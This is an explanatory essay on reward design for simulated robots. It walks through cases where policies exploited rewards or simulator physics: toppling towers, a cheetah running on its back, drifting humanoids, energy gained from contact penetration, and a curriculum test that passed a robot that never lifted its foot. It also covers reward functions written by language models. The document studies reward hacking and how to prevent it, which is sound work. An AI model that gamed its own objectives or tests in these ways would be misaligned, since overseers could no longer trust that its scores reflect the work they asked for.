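Walking is also a cycle, since the legs return to the same positions with every stride. The robot usually has to keep moving at a commanded speed for as long as the command lasts, with no final state to approach. A reward for matching that speed defines the task, so the robot has to receive it on every stride. If the reward were rewritten as a potential, it would cancel out over each stride, and the robot would gain nothing by walking.

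Designers also add terms to change which policy is best. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a simple velocity reward vibrated its legs and earned about as much as one that trotted. If two gaits earn exactly the same return, adding any potential leaves them tied, though the learner may happen to find one before the other. A penalty on motor torque can break the tie, because the gait that uses less torque then has the higher return. Torque also depends on the action, unlike Φ(s), which depends only on the state.

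Habit and convenience also play a part. Xing and colleagues trained their comparison policy with conventional shaping, using twenty-one tuned reward terms. A designer can add another by writing one line and choosing a weight. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most of the reward functions that language models write are also weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

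A designer can combine the two approaches by keeping speed and effort as ordinary rewards and turning hints, such as a bonus for a good starting posture, into potentials. That requires deciding which terms describe the desired behaviour and which only help the robot learn it. This isn't always obvious for a term like torso height. If the robot should walk upright even when crouching would be faster, the designer needs an ordinary reward for height and has to check what else that reward encourages.

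## Walking rewards and what they leave out

People mostly use "walking" to mean moving upright, on the feet, facing forwards, one leg after the other. Matching a commanded speed is only part of that meaning. Speed is much easier to compute than the manner of moving, but a body can gain speed in many ways that nobody would call walking.

### Falling as a way to travel

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

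A rough calculation shows why height raised the score so much. If a uniform tower of height H topples without slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by about H/2. Averaged over ten seconds, its speed is H/20 metres per second, so a 10-metre tower scores 0.5 m/s without using a motor, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A real tower would fall the same way, so this exploits the reward rather than a flaw in the simulated physics. It worked because the search could add height without penalty and the test was short. Over 100 seconds, the same fall would average a tenth of the speed, while a steady walker's average would stay the same.

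Sims's remedy was to let each creature collapse before scoring began, by running the simulation without friction or motor forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking. For swimmers, he gave extra weight to speed in the last part of the test, so that a single push at the start earned less than continued swimming. Some swimmers also gained speed by twitching, but that was a fault in the physics. Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a film of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

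Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures for jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, and the creatures that earned them were again very tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot high into the air. A 70 cm pole that turns upside down raises its foot by 70 cm, ten times the height of a 7 cm jump.

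Sims's second measure scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part, but it failed because it followed one particular block. If the code instead rechecks at every moment which part is lowest, an upside-down creature with its head on the ground scores zero. A tall creature would still score while falling if it pulled up its foot quickly, because its whole body would briefly be clear of the ground. Letting the creature collapse before measuring its jump would remove that loophole too, since a creature lying flat has no height to fall from.

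### The cheetah on its back

A fixed body and a standard benchmark don't remove the problem. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and its policy controls the torque at six joints. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) gives a typical reward for it:

reward = forward velocity − 0.1 × (sum of squared actions)

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and nothing the cheetah does can end it early. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that the widely used Gym version also has no condition for stopping early. The reward has no term for which way up the cheetah is, so it earns as much for covering a metre on its back as on its feet.

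Running on its back is a familiar outcome of training the cheetah on this task. This plausibly begins with a lunge, which produces some forward velocity early in training and can tip the cheetah over. Once it is on its back, any leg movement that pushes it forward raises the reward immediately. Getting up takes effort and may slow the cheetah down before it brings any reward. The cheetah could then get stuck on its back even if running upright would earn more, much as Popov and colleagues' arm could get stuck on flipping the brick.

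*When to Ask for Help* (2022), which studies robots that must request their own resets, treats the same position as a failure. It considers a cheetah's state irreversible once it tilts by more than 120 degrees, and a reset puts it upright again.

Designers can rule out such positions through the reward or through the rule that ends an episode. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* adds terms for height and body angle to the reward for Hopper, a one-legged relative of HalfCheetah. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* bases the four-legged Ant's reward only on forward progress, but ends the episode once the ant has been upside down for one second, which leaves it time to recover from a fall.

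### A modern walking reward, term by term

Rewards for humanoid robots contain more terms. The table follows Seo and colleagues' list of terms for walking at a commanded speed, plus an effort penalty like HalfCheetah's. Most of the right-hand column is inferred from what each term measures.

| Term | What it discourages | What it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking: reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate | Standing still | Any movement that carries the torso at that speed, such as hopping or vibrating the legs |
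| Staying alive: a fixed reward on every step before a fall | Diving forwards | Standing still when walking risks a fall |
| Effort: penalty on large actions or torques | Thrashing | Standing still, or resting a joint against its stop |
| Smoothness: penalty on changes between successive actions | Vibration | Holding an odd position without moving |
| Posture: penalty for tilting the torso or leaving the default pose | Crawling, twisted joints | Stiff legs and very short steps |
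| Foot height: reward for lifting the swinging foot to a target height | Shuffling | Marching on the spot |
| Foot placement: penalty for crossed or turned feet | Tripping over its own feet | A wide, waddling stance |

Several reward terms favor standing still, so their relative sizes matter. Suppose an untrained robot is penalized 0.3 points per step and can't yet earn anything for speed. It loses 300 points if it stays up for 1,000 steps but only 6 if it falls at step 20, so it does best to fall immediately. An alive reward of 0.5 per step fixes this, because each step then earns a net 0.2.

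It can also make standing still more rewarding than walking. A robot that has learned to stand with almost no penalties earns about 0.5 per step. If perfect tracking adds 1, walking earns 1.5 minus its penalties, so standing still earns more once those penalties exceed 1.

Seo and colleagues start with small penalties and increase them as episodes get longer, which happens as the robots learn to stay up. They say this makes exploration considerably simpler. The robot can find a clumsy gait while the penalties are small, then improve it as they grow.

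### A reward that is flat at the top

The shape of a reward term can matter as much as its weight. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) analyses several failures in training one simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall. The paper appeared in October and has not been peer reviewed. Bora worked alone, with a single training seed and no physical robot, so the measurements describe one case, though the mathematics applies more widely.

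A common formula for velocity tracking is

r = exp(−(c − v)²/σ²)

where c is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two diverge. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and never drops below 0. Now let the command be to stand still, so that c = 0, with σ = 0.5. A robot drifting at 0.2 m/s earns exp(−0.04/0.25) = exp(−0.16), or about 0.85. Bora's robot crept forward every time it received a command of zero.

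For small speeds, the formula is close to 1 − v²/σ². The loss depends on the square of the speed, so at a tenth of the drift it is a hundred times smaller. Suppose drifting also brings some advantage that grows in proportion to speed, a·v. Stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still, for example. The total is then roughly

1 − v²/σ² + a·v

At v = 0 the squared term has a slope of zero, so the slope of the total reward is a. For any positive a, the robot therefore earns more by drifting a little than by not drifting at all. The reward is highest at a speed of about aσ²/2.

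With σ = 0.5 and an advantage of a = 0.1, that last expression gives a best drift of only about 1 cm per second, which limits what the argument proves. The full formula peaks at 0.2 m/s only if a is about 1.4. Bora doesn't report how fast the robot crept before the fix, so the size of the original incentive is unknown.

The remedy is a penalty proportional to the speed itself, −λ|v|, known as an L1 cost. The slope of the reward just above zero speed becomes a − λ, which is negative whenever λ is larger than a, so standing still earns more reward than drifting slowly. Bora applied this cost with λ = 1.5, only when the commanded speed was zero, and then measured drift of 0.01 to 0.04 m/s.

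Reducing σ would also shrink the drift. With σ = 0.1, the best drift would be 25 times smaller, but a robot told to walk at 1 m/s that manages 0.5 m/s would earn exp(−25), which is practically nothing, instead of the 0.37 it earns with σ = 0.5. The wider curve guides a learner that is still far from the commanded speed, but it is also flatter near the top.

Since the L1 penalty applies only at rest, the tracking reward for walking commands is still flat near its peak. A robot told to walk at 1 m/s can walk at 0.9 m/s and keep 96% of the tracking reward. Slowing down increases its total reward if it reduces effort and other penalties by more than the lost 4%.

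### A joint with no term of its own

For rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation, which had come from the configuration of a robot that turns at its hips. The robot's waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. Even so, this policy logged a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%).

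A joint can end up at its limit even if its angle affects the reward only slightly. Suppose turning the waist one way adds a small amount, b per radian, to the reward at every angle. Without an opposing term, the best angle is the joint's limit in that direction. If the designer adds a penalty μ(q − q₀)², where q is the angle and q₀ the preferred one, the best angle becomes q₀ + b/(2μ), or the limit if that value lies beyond it. The smoothness penalty doesn't keep the joint away from its limit, because a joint held still doesn't incur it.

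The two rewards include different terms, so the fall rates are the fairer comparison, and the twisted robot fell less often. That could be chance, since the numbers come from one training run, or the twist may have helped on rough ground. If it did help, the designer has to decide how many more falls to accept in exchange for a straight waist.

Bora eventually gave the waist its own command, a target angle of up to 0.7 radians (40 degrees) in either direction, set to zero half the time. After this change, the average error at the end of each training stage was between 3 and 4 degrees.

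Walking rewards can also leave arm movement unconstrained. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* describes the arm-flailing of simulated humanoids in a video by Heess and colleagues as probably a local optimum. Flailing may help a robot balance, and without a large enough penalty, training does little to discourage it.

### A test that averaged away the failure

Training often follows a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult levels with a test before each promotion. Bora's humanoid had to copy a reference motion of standing on one leg and lifting the other. To move up a level, it had to keep its average error, taken over the joints and the whole motion, below 0.25 radians. It passed every time, although it kept both feet on the ground and its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees (about 1.03 radians).

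The logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. If one joint out of ten misses by 1.03 radians for 30% of the motion, it adds 0.3 × 1.03 / 10, or about 0.03 radians, to the average. To fail the test on its own, that joint would have to miss by more than 8 radians, over a full turn. A rule against falling wouldn't have caught the problem, because a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

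Bora recommends testing the largest error among the joints that should move, and checking that the lifted foot presses on the ground with less than 1 newton of force. It also recommends counting how often the test refuses a promotion. The existing test approved all seven promotions at about the fastest rate the schedule allowed, so passing it was no evidence that the robot had learned the skill.

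The robot kept its feet down because the reference pose it was meant to copy was unbalanced. The pose put its centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so copying it would have tipped the robot over. No reward term could have corrected this mistake, and none of the seven changes Bora tried to the rewards, starting conditions and exploration produced a lift. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of where it needed to be. When Bora played this corrected motion directly through the motors, the foot stayed clear of the ground throughout. The averaged curriculum test had hidden the mistake, but it passed every policy and so did not select among them. Bora's argument that a curriculum test is a target of optimisation just as a reward is, because it selects the policies that pass, is therefore too strong for this example.

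### Do fewer terms leave fewer loopholes?

Unlike Bora, who advises covering every joint, Seo and colleagues (2025) use fewer than ten reward terms for humanoid walking, where rewards often have more than twenty. They add a term only when training requires it, and keep the list nearly identical across two robot models and three learning algorithms. They report natural, robust walking in simulation and show policies running on physical robots.

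A reward with fewer terms does have fewer possible conflicts between them. Nine terms form 36 pairs that might conflict, compared with 190 for twenty terms. With fewer weights to tune, a designer can also test more settings and is more likely to notice when one term outweighs another.

However, HalfCheetah's reward has only two terms and leaves a large loophole. The number of terms matters less than how much of the robot's behaviour they cover. Seo and colleagues' penalty for leaving the default pose is a single term meant to keep the joints out of extreme positions. A similar penalty would have discouraged the twisted waist of Bora's robot. A short list of terms can therefore meet Bora's requirement that every powered joint appear somewhere in the reward.

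Other parts of their setup also discourage some behaviour. An episode ends as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. If the robot earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.97, ending the episode loses it future reward worth 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33 steps' reward. This makes crawling or sliding on the back a poor choice, even though no term in the reward refers to either.

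They also push the simulated robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version, and vary friction, mass and motor response. A robot whose gait depends on delicate balance will tend to fall under these conditions. Mirrored copies of the training data encourage a symmetrical gait, which makes a limp less likely. A fifth of the speed commands are zero, so the robot also has to practise standing.

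The experiments don't separate the effect of a short reward from the effects of termination rules, pushes and randomisation. Seo and colleagues' ablations vary features of the learning algorithm, such as normalisation, the discount factor and the number of parallel robots, but keep the reward short. The evidence on physical robots consists of demonstrations. Together, they show that a short reward can be enough when the rest of the training setup is strict. Testing whether the short reward itself prevents exploits would require training with long and short rewards under otherwise identical conditions and comparing the gaits.

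### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write reward code, and later systems followed the approach of Eureka, released in 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes how it works. A language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. The model then receives a summary of how each reward term changed during training and writes a new batch, and the process repeats. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight rewards produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%.

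Later systems screen and select candidate rewards differently. DrEureka (2024) prompts the model for stable, smooth motion and compares the final policies on a real robot. Before training with a new reward, CARD (2025) checks whether the reward ranks stored successes above stored failures. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards and ranks them by people's preferences between videos. RDA (2026) instead uses a model that can interpret images to judge frames of the trained robot against a list of subtasks. The RDA paper reports that feedback such as a success rate had produced policies that reached the goal while ignoring the instruction.

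All these searches optimise at two levels. Training finds a policy that scores well under a reward the model wrote, and the search then keeps the reward that did best on a second measure. If the second measure is faulty, writing better rewards can make the outcome worse, because the search will favour rewards that produce policies exploiting the fault.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found signs that simulated robots exploit shaped rewards in walking and crawling tasks. The researchers ran several reward-design systems under matched conditions, with most searches training 40 policies. On the two HumanoidBench tasks, most systems selected candidates by the benchmark's own reward. For walking, that reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed towards 1 m/s and low effort. None of these terms requires alternating steps or facing forwards, so the researchers' hand-written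 backward hop could score well. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed frantically.

A model that judges images would not necessarily do better. It received twenty frames from each attempt, or about one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode, which is too few to show vibration or measure speed. Some faults don't appear on video at all. In a simulated care task, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

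Checking rewards before training helped little. In some versions of their own system, the researchers required each candidate reward function to give an expert's demonstration more reward than random movement. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they eventually dropped it. By Bora's standard, a check that rejects nothing is uninformative. This one could also miss exploits that appear in neither expert nor random behaviour.

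In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) deliberately gave HalfCheetah a false bonus for running fast with its front end low, to imitate a sensor failure. Random movement is unlikely to trigger the bonus, but an ordinary learner found and exploited it.

Reading the generated reward code also can't replace watching the robot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far the generated rewards were from the benchmarks' own, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on robot-arm tasks, the average distance grew slightly for every system tested. This distance had almost no correlation with how well the resulting policies scored.

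The researchers expect stronger reward-writing models to widen the gap between score and natural movement unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Including it is difficult when people disagree about what looks natural. The two raters, who both helped write the paper, agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed its task (0.83). They had little to disagree about with the humanoids, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. A judge of naturalness may therefore be easier to build for walking than for arm tasks, provided it sees enough frames to follow the gait.

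## Free energy from simulated contact and motion

Most exploits of walking rewards are physically possible, since a real tower can topple and a real humanoid can hop backwards. But no real machine could move like Sims's twitching swimmers or the vibrating soft robots. Their fitness functions measured movement correctly, but the bodies moved using energy that came from the way a simulator advances time in steps, not from their motors.

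### One update of the physics

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every body and updates them once per time step rather than continuously. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) divides each step into three parts. The program checks which shapes touch or overlap, computes the contact forces between them, and then uses all the forces on each body to calculate its new velocity and position.

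The simulator doesn't check for collisions between updates. A foot can be just above the floor at one update and inside it at the next, so the program finds the overlap only after it has happened. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that predicting every collision in a complex scene is intractable, which is why most modern robot simulators step through time instead of stopping at the exact moment of each impact. Such a simulator can avoid overlap only by also moving the bodies back out directly, and the extra collision checks this requires take a lot of computation.

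Simulation time steps vary widely in length. Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, simulated the same Kinova arm in several programs. They used a step of 0.01 seconds in PyBullet and, for stability, 0.0001 seconds in MuJoCo. Shorter steps reduce the errors but take more computing time. Since training can take billions of steps, a designer has good reason to use the longest step that seems to work.

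### How fast twitching gains energy

The simplest way to advance a body is explicit Euler integration, which treats the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step as constant until the end. The resulting error is easy to calculate for a body that swings back and forth. Let x be its distance from the centre and v its velocity, and suppose a spring-like force gives it an acceleration of −ω²x, where ω sets how fast it swings. One step of length h gives

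x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

The body's energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). With the new values it becomes

E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + ω²h²)E

The terms containing xv cancel, so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h², wherever the body is in its swing.

With h = 0.01 seconds, the simulator takes 100 steps per second. At ω = 2 radians per second, a full swing takes about three seconds, and the energy grows by a factor of 1.0004¹⁰⁰, or about 1.04, in one second. At ω = 20, the body swings about three times a second, and the factor is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. A designer who tests the simulator with slow movements could easily miss the 4% error, but an optimiser that tries fast movements gets about 50 times the energy it started with after one second.

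This matches what happened to Sims's swimmers. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when bodies moved faster. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Small parts are probably best because light limbs are easy to swing fast.

A limb in water isn't an ideal spring, so the factor of 50 is only a guide. Drag also removes energy. If it removes half every second, a slow swing ends the second with about half of its starting energy, because the 4% gain is too small to compensate. A fast swing still ends with about 25 times its starting energy. Drag would therefore hide the fault in slow swimmers, but fast ones could still exploit it.

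Changing the order of the calculation removes most of this leak. In semi-implicit Euler integration, which Le Lidec and colleagues use for their comparisons, the program updates the velocity first and then moves the body with the new velocity. For the same oscillator, this method keeps

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

exactly constant, as long as ωh is below 2. The true energy then goes up and down a little but doesn't grow. At ω = 20 and h = 0.01 it stays within about 10% of a fixed value. The simulation still contains errors, but an optimiser can't build them up by repeating the same movement.

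### A foot inside the floor

Contact can add energy much more suddenly. If a 0.1 kg foot is moving down at 1 m/s and is just above the floor at one update, it can be 1 cm inside the floor at the next, 0.01 seconds later. Many simulators then push it out as if the floor were a spring, with a force equal to the stiffness k times the depth d.

A spring compressed by d holds energy ½kd². With k = 10,000 N/m and d = 0.01 m, that is 0.5 J. The foot arrived with ½ × 0.1 kg × (1 m/s)² = 0.05 J. A real spring would have slowed the foot as it sank and stopped it after about 3 mm, storing exactly the energy the foot lost. The simulated foot travelled the whole centimetre without resistance, so the simulated spring holds ten times the energy the foot arrived with.

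The push also lasts for a whole step, which can add even more energy. A force of 100 N acting on 0.1 kg for 0.01 seconds changes its speed by 10 m/s. The foot would leave the floor at 9 m/s, with about 4 J of kinetic energy. By the next update it would be well clear, so nothing would slow it down.

Because the depth is d = vh, the speed cancels when we divide the energy credited by the energy the foot had:

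½k(vh)² / ½mv² = kh²/m

The ratio k/m is ω², the square of the frequency at which the foot would bounce on that spring. The result is again ω²h², which governs the growth in explicit Euler integration. It equals 10 here, but a step of 0.001 seconds reduces it to 0.1 because the foot then sinks at most 1 mm before the floor pushes back. A softer floor would also reduce it, but a standing robot would sink deeper into it.

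### Soft robots that shed cells

In the experiment that produced the vibrating robots, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved bodies made of soft cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step automatically based on the number of cells. It used shorter steps for bodies with more cells, which were expected to be less stable, and longer steps for bodies with few cells.

This let evolution change the accuracy of the physics. According to Lehman and colleagues, creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the longer time step let them sink into the ground, where the simulator's correction made them vibrate. If the correction behaves like a spring, doubling the step doubles the depth and quadruples the energy, so losing cells could benefit a creature even if it also lost muscle. An upward push alone wouldn't move a body sideways, so presumably the cells landed unevenly and friction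 turned some of the bouncing into sideways motion.

The team increased the damping at ground contact, which takes energy out of a bounce. They also raised the minimum size of a creature and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration. The minimum size blocks the particular exploit that evolution had found. The other two changes reduce the energy that a creature of any size gains by sinking into the floor, so they should work better against untried body plans.

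Contact between parts of the same body caused a similar problem for Sims. When he evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air. In correct physics, the two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which can't lift the creature's centre of mass. Either the faulty collision made the creature kick against the ground far too hard, or the simulated forces didn't balance. Lehman and colleagues mention a bug in detecting and responding to collisions, which is consistent with either explanation. After Sims fixed the faults, his creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

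Self-contact remained hard to simulate long afterwards. When Collins and colleagues rotated a single joint of their simulated arm in ODE, an older open-source physics engine, the simulation became unstable. They traced the instability to apparent contacts between parts of the arm model, and tuning the parameters didn't fix it.

### Springs, soft constraints and hard contact

Engines that don't model contact as a plain spring make other errors. Contact between perfectly rigid bodies follows the Signorini condition, under which the bodies may not overlap, the contact force can only push, and the force vanishes as soon as they separate. Because the condition forbids overlap, it gives no formula for the force at a given depth of overlap, so every engine replaces it with something easier to compute.

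| Treatment of contact | How the engine resists overlap | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force grows with depth | Any load sinks in; a long step can add energy; extra contact points make the surface stiffer |
| Soft constraint, as in MuJoCo | One optimisation finds the motion at all contacts together, with some give | Loaded contacts overlap; sliding contacts can lift off and bounce |
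| Hard contact with repeated corrections, as in PhysX | The engine adjusts the contacts one at a time, over several passes | Overlap remains if the passes run out; friction can favour certain directions; false forces can build up inside a grip |

The number of contact points matters because each one acts as a separate spring. Vuong and Pham (2023), in *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly*, used MuJoCo to simulate a box sliding down a slope divided into many small pieces, so that up to 512 points could touch the box at once. The simulated box got stuck because so many springs made the contact force and the friction too large, whereas a real box slid to the bottom, as Newton's laws predict. Vuong and Pham merged similar contact points into a few groups and then scaled their stiffnesses to keep the total under a limit. With the scaling,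 the simulated box closely followed the theoretical path.

MuJoCo lets contacts give way slightly, though it doesn't treat each one as an independent spring. Le Lidec and colleagues criticise it for setting this softness using a small fraction of a matrix that describes how readily the contact points move when pushed. This makes the equations easier to solve but has no basis in the material. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) concludes that the depth of a loaded contact is chosen by the user, so two laboratories can get different overlaps from the same engine.

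MuJoCo's equations also relax the Signorini condition for sliding contacts. Under these equations, a contact point moves upwards at μ times its sliding speed, where μ is the friction coefficient, while the floor is still pushing it up. Because the floor pushes in the direction the point is moving, its push adds energy. Measured with the velocities at the end of the step, the push returns exactly as much power as friction removes. The body can also hover at a height of about h × μ × sliding speed, where h is the time step. With a time step of 0.002 seconds, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a sliding speed of 1 m/s, this height is about 1 mm.

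Le Lidec and colleagues tested the relaxed equations in their own code. A cube that should have slid flat along the floor bounced and lost energy at a visibly wrong rate. The error shrank in proportion to the time step. They consider it an open question whether the error does any harm in robotics. It could matter to an optimiser that rewards fast sliding, but their experiment didn't include one. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) also mentions unphysical behaviour in MuJoCo during slip.

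NVIDIA's Isaac Gym uses PhysX, which aims to simulate hard contact. Engines like it adjust the force at one contact while holding the others fixed, then move on to the next, and repeat the cycle. They can stop before the forces are consistent with each other. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, methods that work contact by contact failed when a 1,000 kg cube rested on a 1 gram cube, and they produced false sideways forces that stretched a resting cube from within. Replacing the circular range of possible friction forces with a square one also made a sliding cube veer off its straight path.

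Early stopping leaves overlap that the engine still has to remove. Bullet, another engine that works this way, uses Baumgarte stabilisation, which gives overlapping bodies a separating speed proportional to the depth of the overlap. If the correction is strong enough to remove the whole overlap in one step, the foot that sank 1 cm in 0.01 seconds leaves at 1 m/s, the speed at which it arrived. The foot bounces when it shouldn't, but it doesn't gain energy. A body can still gain energy if it is pushed into the overlap with little work, for example by being squeezed slowly between two others and then released.

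Some engines prevent overlap better than others. Abuelsamen cites a test in which a simulated Atlas humanoid dropped to the floor. Its feet sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed above it throughout in Dojo, a research engine that applies the no-overlap rule to the positions at the end of each step.

A simulator's name no longer identifies its contact model. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) lists MJX and MuJoCo Warp as GPU versions of MuJoCo, and Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim as built on PhysX. Abuelsamen points out that Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's newer framework, can now also run on MuJoCo Warp. A policy that exploits one engine's contact errors might therefore stop working when someone runs the same Isaac Lab task on a different engine.

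### Sliding, climbing and surfing

Krakovna and colleagues give another example of a simulator bug, a walking robot made of blocks that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground on its side. They credit it to a 2019 video from the YouTube channel Code Bullet. The clip doesn't show which part of the physics was wrong, and sliding alone doesn't prove a bug, since a real robot can also shuffle over a slippery floor. But hooked legs press against each other constantly, so if the simulator kept pushing them apart, the robot would have received a steady corrective force, much as the vibrating soft robots did.

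*NERO*, a video game released in 2005, let players evolve a team of robots while they played. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

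In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, a team of simulated hiders competed against a team of simulated seekers. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Seekers then learned to climb onto a box, hold on to it and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the program moved an agent by applying a force directly to its body, even when it wasn't standing on the ground. A real person on top of a box couldn't move it by pulling on it, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against.

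The team also saw agents exploit contact. Some hiders forced the ramps out of the play area, and some seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. The reward for finding hiders was correct in all of these cases. A more accurate collision calculation might have prevented the launches, but box surfing would still work even with perfect contact and a tiny time step, because the unphysical force was part of the agents' design. Letting agents push only against the ground would prevent it.

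Errors can also make energy disappear. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored them on smooth braking. Evolution quickly found controllers that applied an enormous force. The force was too large a number for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded the plane stopping with no strain on the cable or pilot. As with the twitching swimmers, the fault lay outside the range of motion the programmer had in mind.

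### Pegs that fit where they shouldn't

In assembly tasks, a policy can benefit from overlap between simulated parts without gaining energy. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would bind, so the policy is rewarded for an insertion that would fail in reality.

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated Franka arm to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts. The pegs were 8 to 16 mm across, with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The physics ran at 120 updates a second, so a peg moving at 12 cm/s covered 1 mm between updates, more than the clearance. The team considered some false overlap between parts unavoidable at such speeds and expected a learner to exploit it.

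Their remedy checks each training episode for overlap. The program picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg, tests which of them lie inside the walls of the socket and records the greatest depth, d. It then uses d in two ways:

- A filter discards the episode's return if d is more than 1 mm, so that the episode doesn't contribute to the policy update.
- A weight multiplies the return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls.

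For example, if ε = 1 mm, an episode with no overlap keeps its full return, one with 0.5 mm of overlap keeps 54%, and one with 1 mm keeps 24%.

Tang and colleagues trained policies with neither measure, with each alone and with both, and tested every version in 1,000 simulated trials for each of five random seeds. Success rates were 84.9% to 87.6% with both measures and below 40% otherwise. The range for both measures reflects different criteria for success, from counting every insertion to counting only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap.

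The policies trained without the check scored low both when every insertion counted and under the strict rule. A policy that had learned to cheat would have scored low only under the strict rule, so the experiment doesn't show that these policies had mastered an exploit. It seems more likely that returns from physically impossible episodes disrupted training, and the policies failed to learn to insert the peg by any means. It's less clear why neither the filter nor the weight worked alone. The filter alone treats an insertion with 0.9 mm of overlap as equal to a clean one, and the weight alone still lets badly overlapping episodes into the update, but neither weakness obviously explains a gap of 45 percentage points.

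The weight penalizes overlap only when the return is positive. Multiplying a return of 10 by 0.24 lowers it to 2.4, but multiplying −10 by 0.24 raises it to −2.4, so in a task with negative returns the same formula would reward the robot for overlapping.

The trained policies worked on a real arm, with success rates of 83% to 99% over 600 trials. The robot picked up parts in 158 of 160 attempts and inserted them in 100 of 120. The insertion attempts included 20 with electrical plugs, which the arm had never handled in training, and the policy trained on pegs succeeded in 17 of them. When the robot had to pick up, carry and insert each part in one sequence, it succeeded in 107 of 120 attempts. The overlap check was only one of several reasons for these results, and the robot trials don't isolate how much it contributed. All the simulated comparisons of the check also used a reward based on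 the shape of the parts and a curriculum that varied the peg's starting height. With the other methods in place, replacing that reward with the best alternative lowered success in simulation from 88.6% to 54.2%, and removing the curriculum lowered it to 66.8%. On the real arm, Tang and colleagues also added a controller that accumulates the policy's small corrections, which overcame joint friction.

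When the real robot inserted a part only partway, the cause was almost always wedging, where the part jams at a slight angle. Soft contact in a simulator can hide this jamming. A depth filter removes episodes in which the peg passes through the wall, but the policy still won't encounter realistic jams in training unless the simulator also models friction accurately. Tang and colleagues list more accurate friction among their suggestions for future work.

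### Hands that sink into what they hold

A robot hand is harder to simulate than a foot or a peg because it touches an object at many points at once, each close to slipping, and the object usually weighs much less than the hand. Abuelsamen describes a benchmark by Erez and colleagues, who had written MuJoCo, one of the engines tested. They closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which each engine could still hold it. These time steps ranged from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds. A walking robot is much easier to simulate. On flat ground, the choice of contact model hardly changed how well a simulated quadruped kept to its speed.

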